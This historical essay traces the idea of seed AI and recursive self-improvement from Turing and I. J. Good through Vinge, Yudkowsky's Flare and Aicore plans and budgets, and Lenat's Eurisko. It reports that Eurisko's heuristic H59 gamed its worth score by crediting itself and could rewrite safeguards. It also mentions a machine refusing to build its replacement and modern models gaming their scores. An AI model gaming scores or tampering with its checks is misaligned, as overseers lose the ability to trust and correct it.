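# Early plans for seed AI and the belief that a small team could build a self-improving system

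## What a seed AI is, and what was believed before 1996

A seed AI is a computer program that starts out below human ability, can understand and rewrite its own code, and is meant to keep doing so until it exceeds human ability. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a few writers and programmers expected that someone could build one within about ten years, and some of them came to think a handful of people would be enough. One of them was the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, in July 2000 to build one. Most parts of the idea were older. The British statistician I. J. Good, who contributed the most to them, thought the first machine would be very expensive.

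LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later started, credits him with the term "seed AI" and defines it as an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work) that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human help. People write a modest first version, which need not be general, and the program does the rest of the work on itself.

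That work is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to the system also makes it better at finding the next one. Ordinary machine learning usually doesn't improve the learning method itself. A chess program that learns from its games gets better at chess, but it keeps learning in the way its programmer specified. Good (1959) had already drawn this distinction in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM. He defined an organization as learning if it uses experience to modify its procedure for reaching an aim, in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method of modifying is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and when experience improves that one too, he called it learning of type II.

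Suppose a program for routing delivery vans has two parts, a planner that chooses the routes and an improver that changes the planner's code. Each night the improver makes small changes to the planner, tests each one on old orders, and keeps any that shorten the routes. It finds one useful change a night. The programmer then lets the improver work on copies of its own code, scoring each copy by how many useful changes to the planner it finds. One copy finds two a night because it no longer tries changes to lines of code that the planner rarely runs. That copy replaces the original improver and continues the search for a still better one.

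Repeated self-improvement accelerates only if the improver's speed grows faster than the work needed to find the next improvement. Suppose each round makes the improver twice as fast, while the next improvement takes one and a half times as much searching. Each round then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 days, all the later rounds together take less than 300 more, however many there are. If the next improvement instead takes three times as much searching, the rounds take 100, 150 and 225 days, and the process bogs down. Real programs tended to bog down, so often that some researchers dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007) examined that label in *Self-improving AI*.

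Good called the favorable case an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats it as growth through reinvestment, with thinking in place of capital. The Singularity is a wider term. In the writing discussed here, it means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence by any route, and the break with the past that follows.

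### Turing's child and the Dartmouth summer

Researchers have hoped to save labor by starting small since the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by considering writing an adult mind directly. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, if they threw nothing away. He preferred to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. He assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. Hall estimates that the teaching would take a fraction of one adult's time over twenty years, less than 1% of the labor needed to write the adult mind directly.

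Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could easily write something similar. If the mechanism turns out to be large, his plan saves little of the 3,000 years of work. Seed AI relies on the same guess and takes a further risk, because Turing's child has a human teacher, whereas the seed has to do much of its own redesign.

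Self-improvement was on the agenda when the field got its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for ten men and two months in the summer of 1956, partly to find out how machines could "improve themselves". The four proposers thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably do this, and that some existing schemes for it deserved study. They estimated the cost at $13,500, according to the AI World Society (AIWS). The team and budget were small, but the proposers promised only a significant advance on one or more of their problems.

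### Good: a machine with a very high price

Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, and he kept returning to the question of what an intelligent machine would cost. In the 1959 lecture he supposed that a good enough machine might cost $100 million. People could then set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He compared this sum with the $100,000 grant attracted by Frank Rosenblatt, inventor of the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half. He also expected the change to be abrupt, since a mechanical brain would be of little use until it approached a critical size. He therefore favored simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

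Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to describing a seed AI. His first target was a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. A selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, in which case they could let it improve itself. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

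He also thought America and Russia might build the first two machines, and he was oddly relaxed about that. The machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. He wanted there to be a single machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. His account doesn't mention anyone holding back, or anyone cutting corners to get ahead of a rival.

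Three years later, Good's famous *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. People would never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

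Good then discussed money, in pages that later writers quote much less. Simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and used that amount as a unit. The machine might be worth a million Keyneses, though he noted that the value could be negative. But he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of one Keynes, or £100 million, and even that might be hard to raise before the machine was built. At the exchange rate of the day, this was about $280 million, less than 1/300 of the cost of a full simulation.

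Good believed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He expected that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would encourage large grants, so he had in mind a builder with outside funding. He did not name an institution or a staff size, but he expected the machine to have a multimillion-dollar computer as a minor accessory. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

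Good does not mention rival builders when he discusses the machine's value and cost. Restraint would have made little sense to him, since he claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building the machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note written that year for a computing award, which Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

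### Vinge: no builder, and no way to stop

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, had made the point about competition five years earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that "wakes up" along with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

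Vinge's paper proposes no project or budget. He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which other people were already paying for. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, most participants thought machines with the raw power of a brain were ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of that power, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and so to arrive only once hardware was well past the brain's level.

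Vinge thought the people who finally succeeded might not expect it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they "were just tweaking some parameters". This is very different from Good's picture of a patron and a hundred million pounds. If hardware gets cheaper for everybody, and the last step can be an adjustment that surprises the person making it, almost anyone could be the builder, though Vinge did not draw that conclusion himself. He gave more attention to the third route, joining people to computers, which he thought was probably much easier than pure AI.

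Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Banning such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He applied the same reasoning to safeguards. Rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the dangerous kind. Vinge thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and a reader who hoped to trigger it could take that as encouragement.

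### Where the small-team idea grew

Such readers found each other by email. The Extropians list began in 1991 as an offshoot of *Extropy*, a journal that Max More and Tom Bell had launched in 1988. Its members argued about life extension, digital money, machine intelligence and copying minds into computers, often with a libertarian distrust of large institutions. In 2000 Yudkowsky started a narrower list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top level of a scale on which he had ranked technological ideas, including the Singularity at level four, by how startling people find them.

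K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, and it brought some of the same people together in person. It focused on nanotechnology, particularly Drexler's proposal for machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Anyone who took this proposal seriously was used to the idea that one small working device might build all the others.

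Peterson also coined the term "open source" in 1998, for software whose code anyone may read and change. Its great success was Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began in 1991 and volunteers extended over the internet. Netscape, a browser company founded about sixteen months earlier, was worth close to $3 billion on its first day of trading in August 1995. Programmers in their teens and twenties found it quite believable that a few clever people with ordinary computers could outdo a large institution.

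These cases are weak evidence about seed AI, because nobody had written a working mind in code that a team could improve on. Torvalds was writing a new version of a kind of system engineers had understood for two decades, and Netscape's founders included people who had already built a successful browser.

### Three meanings of "small"

A "small" project can mean one with few people, little money, or little compute, the amount of computer processing it uses. These often go together, but not always. Linux had little money but soon had a great many people, and a lone programmer with time on a government supercomputer has a lot of compute. Turing estimated the people needed, at sixty workers, while Good estimated the money, at $100 billion, based on a guess about compute, that the machine would need one artificial neuron for each real one.

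Compute was the hardest of the three to get around. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the fastest computer then available at 1.5 trillion operations a second. The US government had ordered one twice as fast, for $94 million, to work on its nuclear weapons. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would increase computing power only very modestly in the short term. A group with a few desktop computers had thousands of times less power than that, and could hope to succeed only if prices fell far enough in time or if a mind needed much less processing than a brain seems to use. Vinge had called the second possibility, a human-equivalent mind that ran slowly on weaker hardware, far-fetched.

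## 1998–2002: How a seed AI was meant to work

On September 7, 1998, Yudkowsky, then eighteen, told the Extropians list about a web page he was writing, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. It was 210 kilobytes long and about half finished. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) traced the page to an argument with Max More, who had challenged the claim that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the human level. One alternative title Yudkowsky offered was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

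In May 2000 Yudkowsky published a second version, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, in which he wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). By 2001 he had expanded it into *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. He then wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a more academic account for a collection of papers on AGI. All of these texts rely on recursive self-improvement. In November 1999 Yudkowsky expected this process to continue until the program reached the limits of its hardware or was intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

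### Modules and a sense for code

The 1998 design has a set of domain modules, or "domdules", each for one kind of subject matter, and a model of the world that joins them. Yudkowsky took the pattern from research on vision. The neuroscientist David Marr had described how sight turns a flat image into solid objects through layers of increasingly complex features, and he called the middle layer "2½-D". Yudkowsky thought programmers could write similar layers for other subjects. He cared most about source code, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, wrote that "we need 2.5D code".

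The design also has a sequence of four abilities: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. When a reader asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" its own code, Yudkowsky, in *Re: seed AI*, referred him to that sequence. For example, to understand a program that plays tic-tac-toe, the AI would first need a representation of the code that it can inspect. It would then notice features, such as a line that uses a memory address without checking that the address is valid, and larger structures, such as a search through possible moves. It would understand the code when it connected those structures with playing tic-tac-toe. To invent, it would start from the purpose and work back to new code that serves it.

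The "codic cortex" was the part of a seed AI that would perceive code. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) meant the comparison with the brain's visual cortex to be exact. Human programmers read line by line and soon lose track of how the lines fit together, whereas an AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. He suggested that one way to build it was to simulate each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and use the results as a picture of what the line does.

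Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, didn't see how this could work. In a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, small animals called watchmakers improve a ship's coffee maker by instinct, though they have never tasted coffee. Finney (2000), in *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, found the watchmakers implausible and the codic cortex not much better. He thought you have to know what a device is for before you can improve it. Without that knowledge, he thought, the cortex could do little more than an optimizing compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what it does.

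Four days later Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. "A codic cortex doesn't write code," he wrote. "It sees code." The rest of the mind would have to supply the purpose, so the cortex would not be a shortcut to general intelligence.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose the program's routine for recalling stored concepts is slow. The program reads the routine through its codic cortex and finds that it keeps the concepts in a linked list, where each item holds the address of the next. Because the program knows what the routine is for, it recognizes that an array, a numbered row of slots, would do the same job. It writes a version that uses an array, runs both versions on sample inputs, and checks that they return the same concepts. If the new version is faster, the program replaces the old one with it. All the program's later thinking, including its thinking about code, then goes a little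 faster.

Yudkowsky placed a change like this at the second of four stages in a seed AI's understanding of code. At the first stage, the program can only do what an optimizing compiler does. At the second, it can replace one algorithm with another that serves the same simple purpose. AI in 2002 could not yet do this if the program had to work out the equivalence itself. At the third, the program can connect algorithms with internal measures of usefulness, such as how fast it recalls a concept and how much the concept helps, so it can invent and test new algorithms. At the fourth, it can connect its source code with an idea of intelligence as a whole and add a new kind of thought process.

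At first, people would do most of the work, choosing small parts of the program for it to improve and supplying a clear measure of success for each. Yudkowsky called this a chicken-and-egg limit, because a program too weak to understand a complex system is also too weak to understand itself. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

The loop has gaps at its most important points. Recall speed is easy to measure, but at the fourth stage the program needs a way to tell whether a new thought process has made it more intelligent overall, and the description of that stage doesn't include one. Yudkowsky also didn't know at what point the loop would keep going without people instead of stalling, or how fast progress would be after that.

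The largest gap was general intelligence, which the account of self-improvement assumes. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, making the program improve itself 10%, and making it "Friendly" 10%. "Friendly" was his term for AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way.

### The other 80%

*Levels of Organization* proposes five layers: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky introduced them by asking the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with a square base and smoothed edges, because sharp glass cuts. The concept "triangular" had reshaped his mental image of a bulb, and knowledge about glass had then altered the result, all in under a second. A concept therefore has to both recognize things in a sensory image and change the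 image. AI programs of the time usually stored "light bulb" as a label linked to other labels, which can do neither.

Yudkowsky compared such programs to an attempt at "Artificial Addition" by researchers who don't know how adding works. They enter sums one at a time, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. A full table for 32-bit numbers would need eighteen billion billion entries. In the parable, hopeful futurists blame the failure on too little computing power, but the researchers actually lack a short procedure for adding. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was somewhat unfair and proved nothing about real AI.

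In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to his SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2001) described how he meant to build the layers, beginning with a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance, set up general machinery to produce it, and debug the machinery until it did. They would write the concept of "three billiard balls" by hand, then delete it and put the program in a simple simulated world where the concept was useful, to see if it came back. Later the program would have to form the concept of "number" unaided, which he expected to be extremely difficult. He thought the program might learn tic-tac-toe along the way.

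Eventually the program would rewrite itself from Flare, a programming language then in planning, into machine code of its own design. After that, the work would look more like teaching than programming. Yudkowsky said he had left out memory, the senses and "whole bunches of stuff". The plan assumed that one kind of self-improvement, rules that improve other rules, would run in the background from the start. An earlier program had already done some of this.

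### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko at Stanford University between 1976 and the early 1980s. Yudkowsky later called it possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, according to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a post on a site connected with LessWrong. Eurisko grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM, the "Automated Mathematician". *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics (rules of thumb), such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version". By modifying and combining concepts, AM arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce fewer useful concepts and defined things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

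Lenat decided that AM's heuristics, written for sets, didn't suit the numbers it had found, and that a program should also be able to find new heuristics. In Eurisko, each concept was a record with labeled slots, including one for its "worth" on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each heuristic was the same kind of record, so a heuristic could work on other heuristics just as it worked on numbers or spaceships.

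*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of the program Eurisko changing its own heuristics. One heuristic was to generalize anything that often succeeded. A heuristic called H12 had, so Eurisko replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was not useful any more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well each did, and the one against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent.

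Eurisko became famous through Traveller, a science-fiction war game whose national tournament gave each player a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet. Lenat had never played it. He entered 146 concepts by hand, from types of weapon to the idea of a game, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles of two to thirty minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. According to Johnson, it simulated some 10,000 battles.

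The fleet Eurisko arrived at for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and armed with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left the opponent with one ship and Eurisko's side with 46. Lenat won the tournament. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again. He told Johnson that the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he won again.

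Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules and discovered little about naval design. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The program ran for 1,300 hours on Xerox computers, usually overnight, but it relied heavily on Lenat to improve. Each morning he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

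Circuit design took about ten times as much computing. Eurisko had to find devices for three-dimensional chips, which were then so new that there were no human experts. It began at the level of electric charges moving through semiconductors and quickly reinvented some standard components. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, decided that this level was too low and moved the search up to conduction paths. There Eurisko found a simple device that computed two logical functions at once, and Lenat's group made it the basic building block of its designs. Eurisko also found a memory cell that, Lenat wrote, would work best on the surface of a Möbius strip.

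### Eurisko's own code, and why it stalled

Eurisko's attempts to improve its own code bear more directly on seed AI, and most of them failed. Lenat let it modify the loop that chose its tasks, but every change it made there produced bugs. Elsewhere it tried replacing one equality test with a faster, narrower one. Most of these substitutions were useless or wrong, though a few improved the code. Lenat concluded that a large program is too delicately balanced for random changes, and that Eurisko succeeded only with code he had already divided into small pieces and labeled by purpose. In Yudkowsky's terms, Lenat had done much of the noticing and understanding for Eurisko.

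One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited until he saw that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added, so he finally protected a small part of the program from their changes. Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed, but it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

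Lenat and Brown reported in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that discovering new heuristics was much harder than Lenat first realized. AM had done well because short pieces of Lisp, the language it was written in, often correspond to useful mathematical ideas, so a small change to one often produces another. Heuristics in Lisp could run to more than a page, and random changes nearly always ruined them. Changes began to work after Lenat had spent years inventing more specific slots, which shrank the average piece of code in each from 60 lines to 3. But a new subject needed new slots, and Eurisko seldom found those itself. After about 500 hours on mathematics, it had found 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to mathematics.

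Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt both programs, pointed out a related limit in *Discovery Systems* (1987). A fixed starting vocabulary gives only a limited number of new ideas. If a program combines its concepts in pairs, 100 concepts yield at most 10,000 combinations for each way of combining them. To go further, the program has to build on its own results, so they must be in a form it can use. AM's step from lists to numbers didn't meet this requirement, because the heuristic responsible couldn't work on the numbers it produced and so was useful only once.

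In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky gave a different explanation for why nothing came of Eurisko. He guessed that others had neglected its methods because Lenat hadn't released the code and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. That is partly fair, but Haase rebuilt much of it and ran into limits in the method. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a long project to enter everyday knowledge by hand. White_Flame, a programmer, writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat first intended Cyc to supply Eurisko with knowledge. White_Flame found the Eurisko code in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a working version in *EURISKO*.

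Eurisko was largely the work of one programmer, Lenat, which made it an encouraging example for anyone with a small team. But two colleagues built its underlying language with him, and the mathematician Woody Bledsoe and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon helped condense AM's 243 heuristics into fifty. Xerox and two military research agencies paid for the work, and Lenat had far more computing power than a hobbyist of the time.

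### Why insight looked like the scarce input

In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a September 1998 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky described the history of AI as a series of insights, each of which could be stated in a sentence or two. Eurisko's insight was that heuristics for any subject can also improve heuristics. Neural networks contributed the idea of capturing a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it. He considered genius fully equal to experience. If AI advances through ideas like these, one person who understands them all might be able to combine them, and the size of the organization matters much less.

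Data played little part in these plans. Yudkowsky thought an AI needed a world to perceive, but that code could be that world, and the program would have plenty of its own code. Hardware did matter to him. In 1999 he said that building the AI would take "massive hardware" and open-source volunteers, and in 2002 he estimated that the brain had far more raw computing power than any existing machine. But hardware was getting cheaper every year, and he thought an impressive early result might attract the money to buy much more, whereas nobody else was going to supply the design.

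Someone on the list had objected that Yudkowsky called Eurisko a big win while ignoring the lesson Lenat had drawn from it. The objection was a good one, because Eurisko needed new human insight for each subject. It needed 146 concepts for Traveller and an engineer to choose the right level for circuits. It also needed Lenat to throw out the bad rules every morning. A seed AI saves labor only if its programmers can stop doing this kind of work.

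Today's leading systems are large language models, neural networks that get most of their knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text and code and then by further training on tasks. Their programmers don't write in a concept of "three" or a sense for code. In 2002 Yudkowsky classed neural networks among tools that were useful for many problems but were no substitute for a designed mind. With enough data and compute, general-purpose training went much further than he had expected.

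Neural networks now learn several parts of his design. Image networks develop layers of features that run from edges to whole objects, much as Marr described. Language models can program well without a hand-built codic cortex, and many work through a hard problem in words before answering, which resembles his top layer, deliberation. Programmers also use models to propose changes to code, run automatic tests and keep the changes that score best. This works well where the score is reliable, as it did for Lenat's fleets. Models in training find ways to raise their score without doing the task, as H59 did, and developers still try to keep the scoring code out of the models' reach.

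## January 2000: A plan that called for an industry and a large budget

*Coding a Transhuman AI* described a machine, and on January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky, by then twenty, told the Extropians list that he had published a plan for getting one built. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) was 403 kilobytes long and had a target date of 2010. In it he ruled out a lone project, writing that a mind was too complex for "any one project with a realistic level of funding". He later marked much of the plan as obsolete, but when he published it he intended to spend his life carrying it out.

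His reason was the amount of programming required. A group working alone would spend all its money writing and debugging a few simple algorithms and crude versions of the tools it needed to make better tools. He thought AI researchers had fooled themselves about this for decades. They had planned for small projects on weak computers, so they had adopted theories of the mind that made small projects look sufficient.

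He reconciled this with his view that AI had advanced through a series of short insights by assuming that he already had most of the insights. John McCarthy, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, had once said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that it now needed only one Drexler, which he aspired to be, and the 0.3 Manhattan Projects, which still meant an enormous amount of labor for other people.

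He had wanted such a plan for years. In *Plan in Advance* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he asked the Extropians for complete plans for every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion, explaining that he was bad at long sequences of steps. In March 1999 he proposed a foundation that would start with a few million dollars. In *NOW: What needs doing* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that its staff would turn his design into code, ask Silicon Valley's rich for money, and use a website to recruit as many programmers as a Manhattan Project would need. On April 28, 1999, he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map the full path.

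### An industry to build the seed

The plan took Linux and the Web as its models. A few people had written the Web's core standards, and millions of others had supplied the pages. Yudkowsky wanted a small group to write the core of an AI, called Aicore, and give it away with its source code. He argued that every brilliant idea drains a closed project's resources, because the project has to pay someone to develop it, whereas ideas in an open project attract programmers who develop them for free. But open-source projects also need users, who find bugs and contribute improvements, so Aicore had to be useful enough that businesses would want it.

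He proposed to sell it as a programming aid. Earlier AI companies had promised to replace human experts, and he considered that a risky promise to make. By his figures, information technology already accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that found bugs and cut development costs could pay for itself even if it was not very intelligent. A program that can find faults in other people's code also has some of the abilities it needs to find faults in its own. If software firms prospered, their customers would keep buying computers, and those sales would pay for the increasingly expensive factories that made faster chips.

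The first version, Aicore One, would have the domdules of the 1998 design, with programmers writing most of its knowledge by hand. A company that wanted to analyze its cash flow would have its programmers write a domdule for cash flow and connect it to the standard ones for goals, causes and planning. If the AI had learned to look for anomalies in some other subject, it could soon look for them in the accounts. Yudkowsky thought matching Eurisko would be enough for the early stages. At first, two domdules might work together only if the programmer who wrote one knew about the other. Eurisko had depended on Lenat, and an industry would make up for this by brute force, with thousands of companies paying people to write in the concepts for their own subjects.

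Flare, the programming language, was the other half of the technical plan. It would store programs, data and eventually the state of a running program in XML, a text format that wraps each item in labels. Software can add labels to an XML document without disturbing the rest. One part of an AI could therefore attach a note to a piece of code, such as a warning that a loop repeats work, and another part could act on it. A quick first version, Flare Zero, would have 50% to 80% of the intended functions. Later versions would build Aicore into the language.

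Yudkowsky expected that after a few years Aicore would understand programs well enough to translate them from Flare into fast machine code and back. He called this stage the self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen. Aicore could then read and speed up all of its own code. He doubted this would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, because he expected it to produce a superbly tuned version of the same design rather than a new one.

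Copies of Aicore around the world would meanwhile share what they learned through a "Planetary AI Pool". One word processor might find that users who make regular entries in a document like to have the date added, and other word processors could download the trick. Yudkowsky worried that the copies would find all the easy improvements in the first two days, after which companies would have no reason to take part. Lenat's AM had stalled in much the same way. In the last stage, researchers would turn the best Aicore into a true seed AI, called Elisson, by explaining every level of its design to it.

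He hoped to release Flare Zero within a year and to have an Aicore that "does something cool" in two or three. He didn't expect many users for four years. That left six years for everything else if he wanted to finish by 2010, or about one year if he wanted to finish by 2005, the date he preferred and had on a T-shirt. Both dates were targets. He guessed that AI would arrive in about 2020 at the current pace, but he wanted it to come before nanotechnological weapons, which he expected by about 2010.

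Yudkowsky called Flare the most conventional project in the plan and thought that, after a month of writing it up, he could hand it to any competent and creative programmer. He had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and he apologized for describing "vaporware", software that has been promised but not built. In 2001 Adrian Tymes, a reader of the plan, objected that the later stages depended on Flare solving certain problems, and that without a specification nobody could tell how it would solve them.

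The Singularity Institute launched the Flare project in July 2001. In KurzweilAI's report, *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky said that existing tools for AI were inadequate and that Flare would let an AI modify its own source code. The Flare Project listed a team of five, led by the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. In August, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that Flare was necessary for AI but would not determine its shape. The team never delivered a finished language, which suggests that the plan was optimistic in allowing a month to write up Flare, the simplest item on its schedule. It is little evidence about whether an industry would have grown up around Aicore, which nobody released.

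### The budget

Yudkowsky wanted a nonprofit, to be called the Singularity Institute, to employ the core programmers and raise money. He divided its growth into stages according to how much it could spend.

| Stage | Funding | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal shell | $1,000 to $12,000 | Nonprofit status and a board, so that the institute could apply for grants |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least one full-time programmer each on Flare and Aicore |
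| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid advocate, offices, and perhaps a minimal start on the seed AI |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Full seed AI research, supporting work in cognitive science, and large publicity campaigns |

He thought the institute should "definitely be able to make it to the Singularity" only at the last level. He warned that all of these figures might be wrong even in their order of magnitude, because he had found very little information about what nonprofits cost to run. For the short-term stage, he used as a guide the Foresight Institute, which had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff members in 1999.

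To begin, he wanted about $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for three years. This would fund him and one other programmer at $50,000 a year each, including all other costs. With only $30,000, he would start anyway and hope that the work attracted a donor. With no money, three part-time volunteers could make a very slow start. He did not think that two full-time programmers were likely to reach the Singularity. Their job was to produce something good enough to attract the next round of funding, and by the end the project would need at least 300 times as much.

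Yet he also wrote that an institute of a couple of dozen people, some of them publicists, could probably get all the way there "given unlimited time". This seems to contradict his claim that no one project could do it. The two claims could both be true if volunteers and companies did most of the work at their own expense. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he had imagined AI tools joining all the world's corporate software into one system after about five years and $100 billion, which businesses would presumably have to spend and which a budget for the institute alone would not include.

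He also wanted a large budget so that the work would go faster. He thought that even with $10 million, the institute could take Flare and Aicore as far as it needed to if it had no deadline. He believed that a small staff of a couple of dozen people could direct the whole effort, but that they needed an industry around them because a mind took so much programming. If he came to think that it took much less, that staff could be the entire project.

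The cost of compute was harder to plan for because Yudkowsky did not know how much the seed AI would need. If the institute's own computers were not enough, he proposed to rent the best supercomputer available for a few days, for a couple of million dollars. If the seed AI failed there too, the researchers would keep improving it until someone built a significantly better supercomputer. He expected commercial AI to help here too, by creating demand for very large computers that other people would build and rent out.

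### Who would pay, and who would work

Yudkowsky expected most of the money to come from rich people in Silicon Valley. Foundations were a good early source, but they usually pay for particular projects, and he wanted donors who would let him spend money wherever it did the most good. As a last resort, he was willing to shape Aicore into an AI that taught children mathematics, which more foundations might support. He thought only individuals could take the institute to its final stage, and he hoped it would become the favorite charity of "every technomillionaire". He didn't count on small gifts, because even charities that ask for them typically get 80% of their income from a few large donors.

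He rejected venture capital. In 1996 he had written that a serious push for the Singularity should have either venture capitalists or one rich backer behind it, and that anything else was "just *asking* to become a cult". By 2000 he thought that a company would take too long to build and had a 90% chance of failing, and that investors would want to own the core software. Venture capital would also give him ten full-time programmers instead of one full-time programmer and a thousand volunteers, which he considered a bad trade. He knew of three potential volunteers at the time, all part-time.

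Investors were also unlikely to accept that profit was a side effect. According to a December 2004 message to the SL4 list, people who court venture capitalists end up persuading themselves, and start trying to prove that AI can make money instead of working on the problem that matters most. Yudkowsky was happy for separate companies to sell support for Flare, as others did for Linux, and hoped some of his allies would get rich that way and donate.

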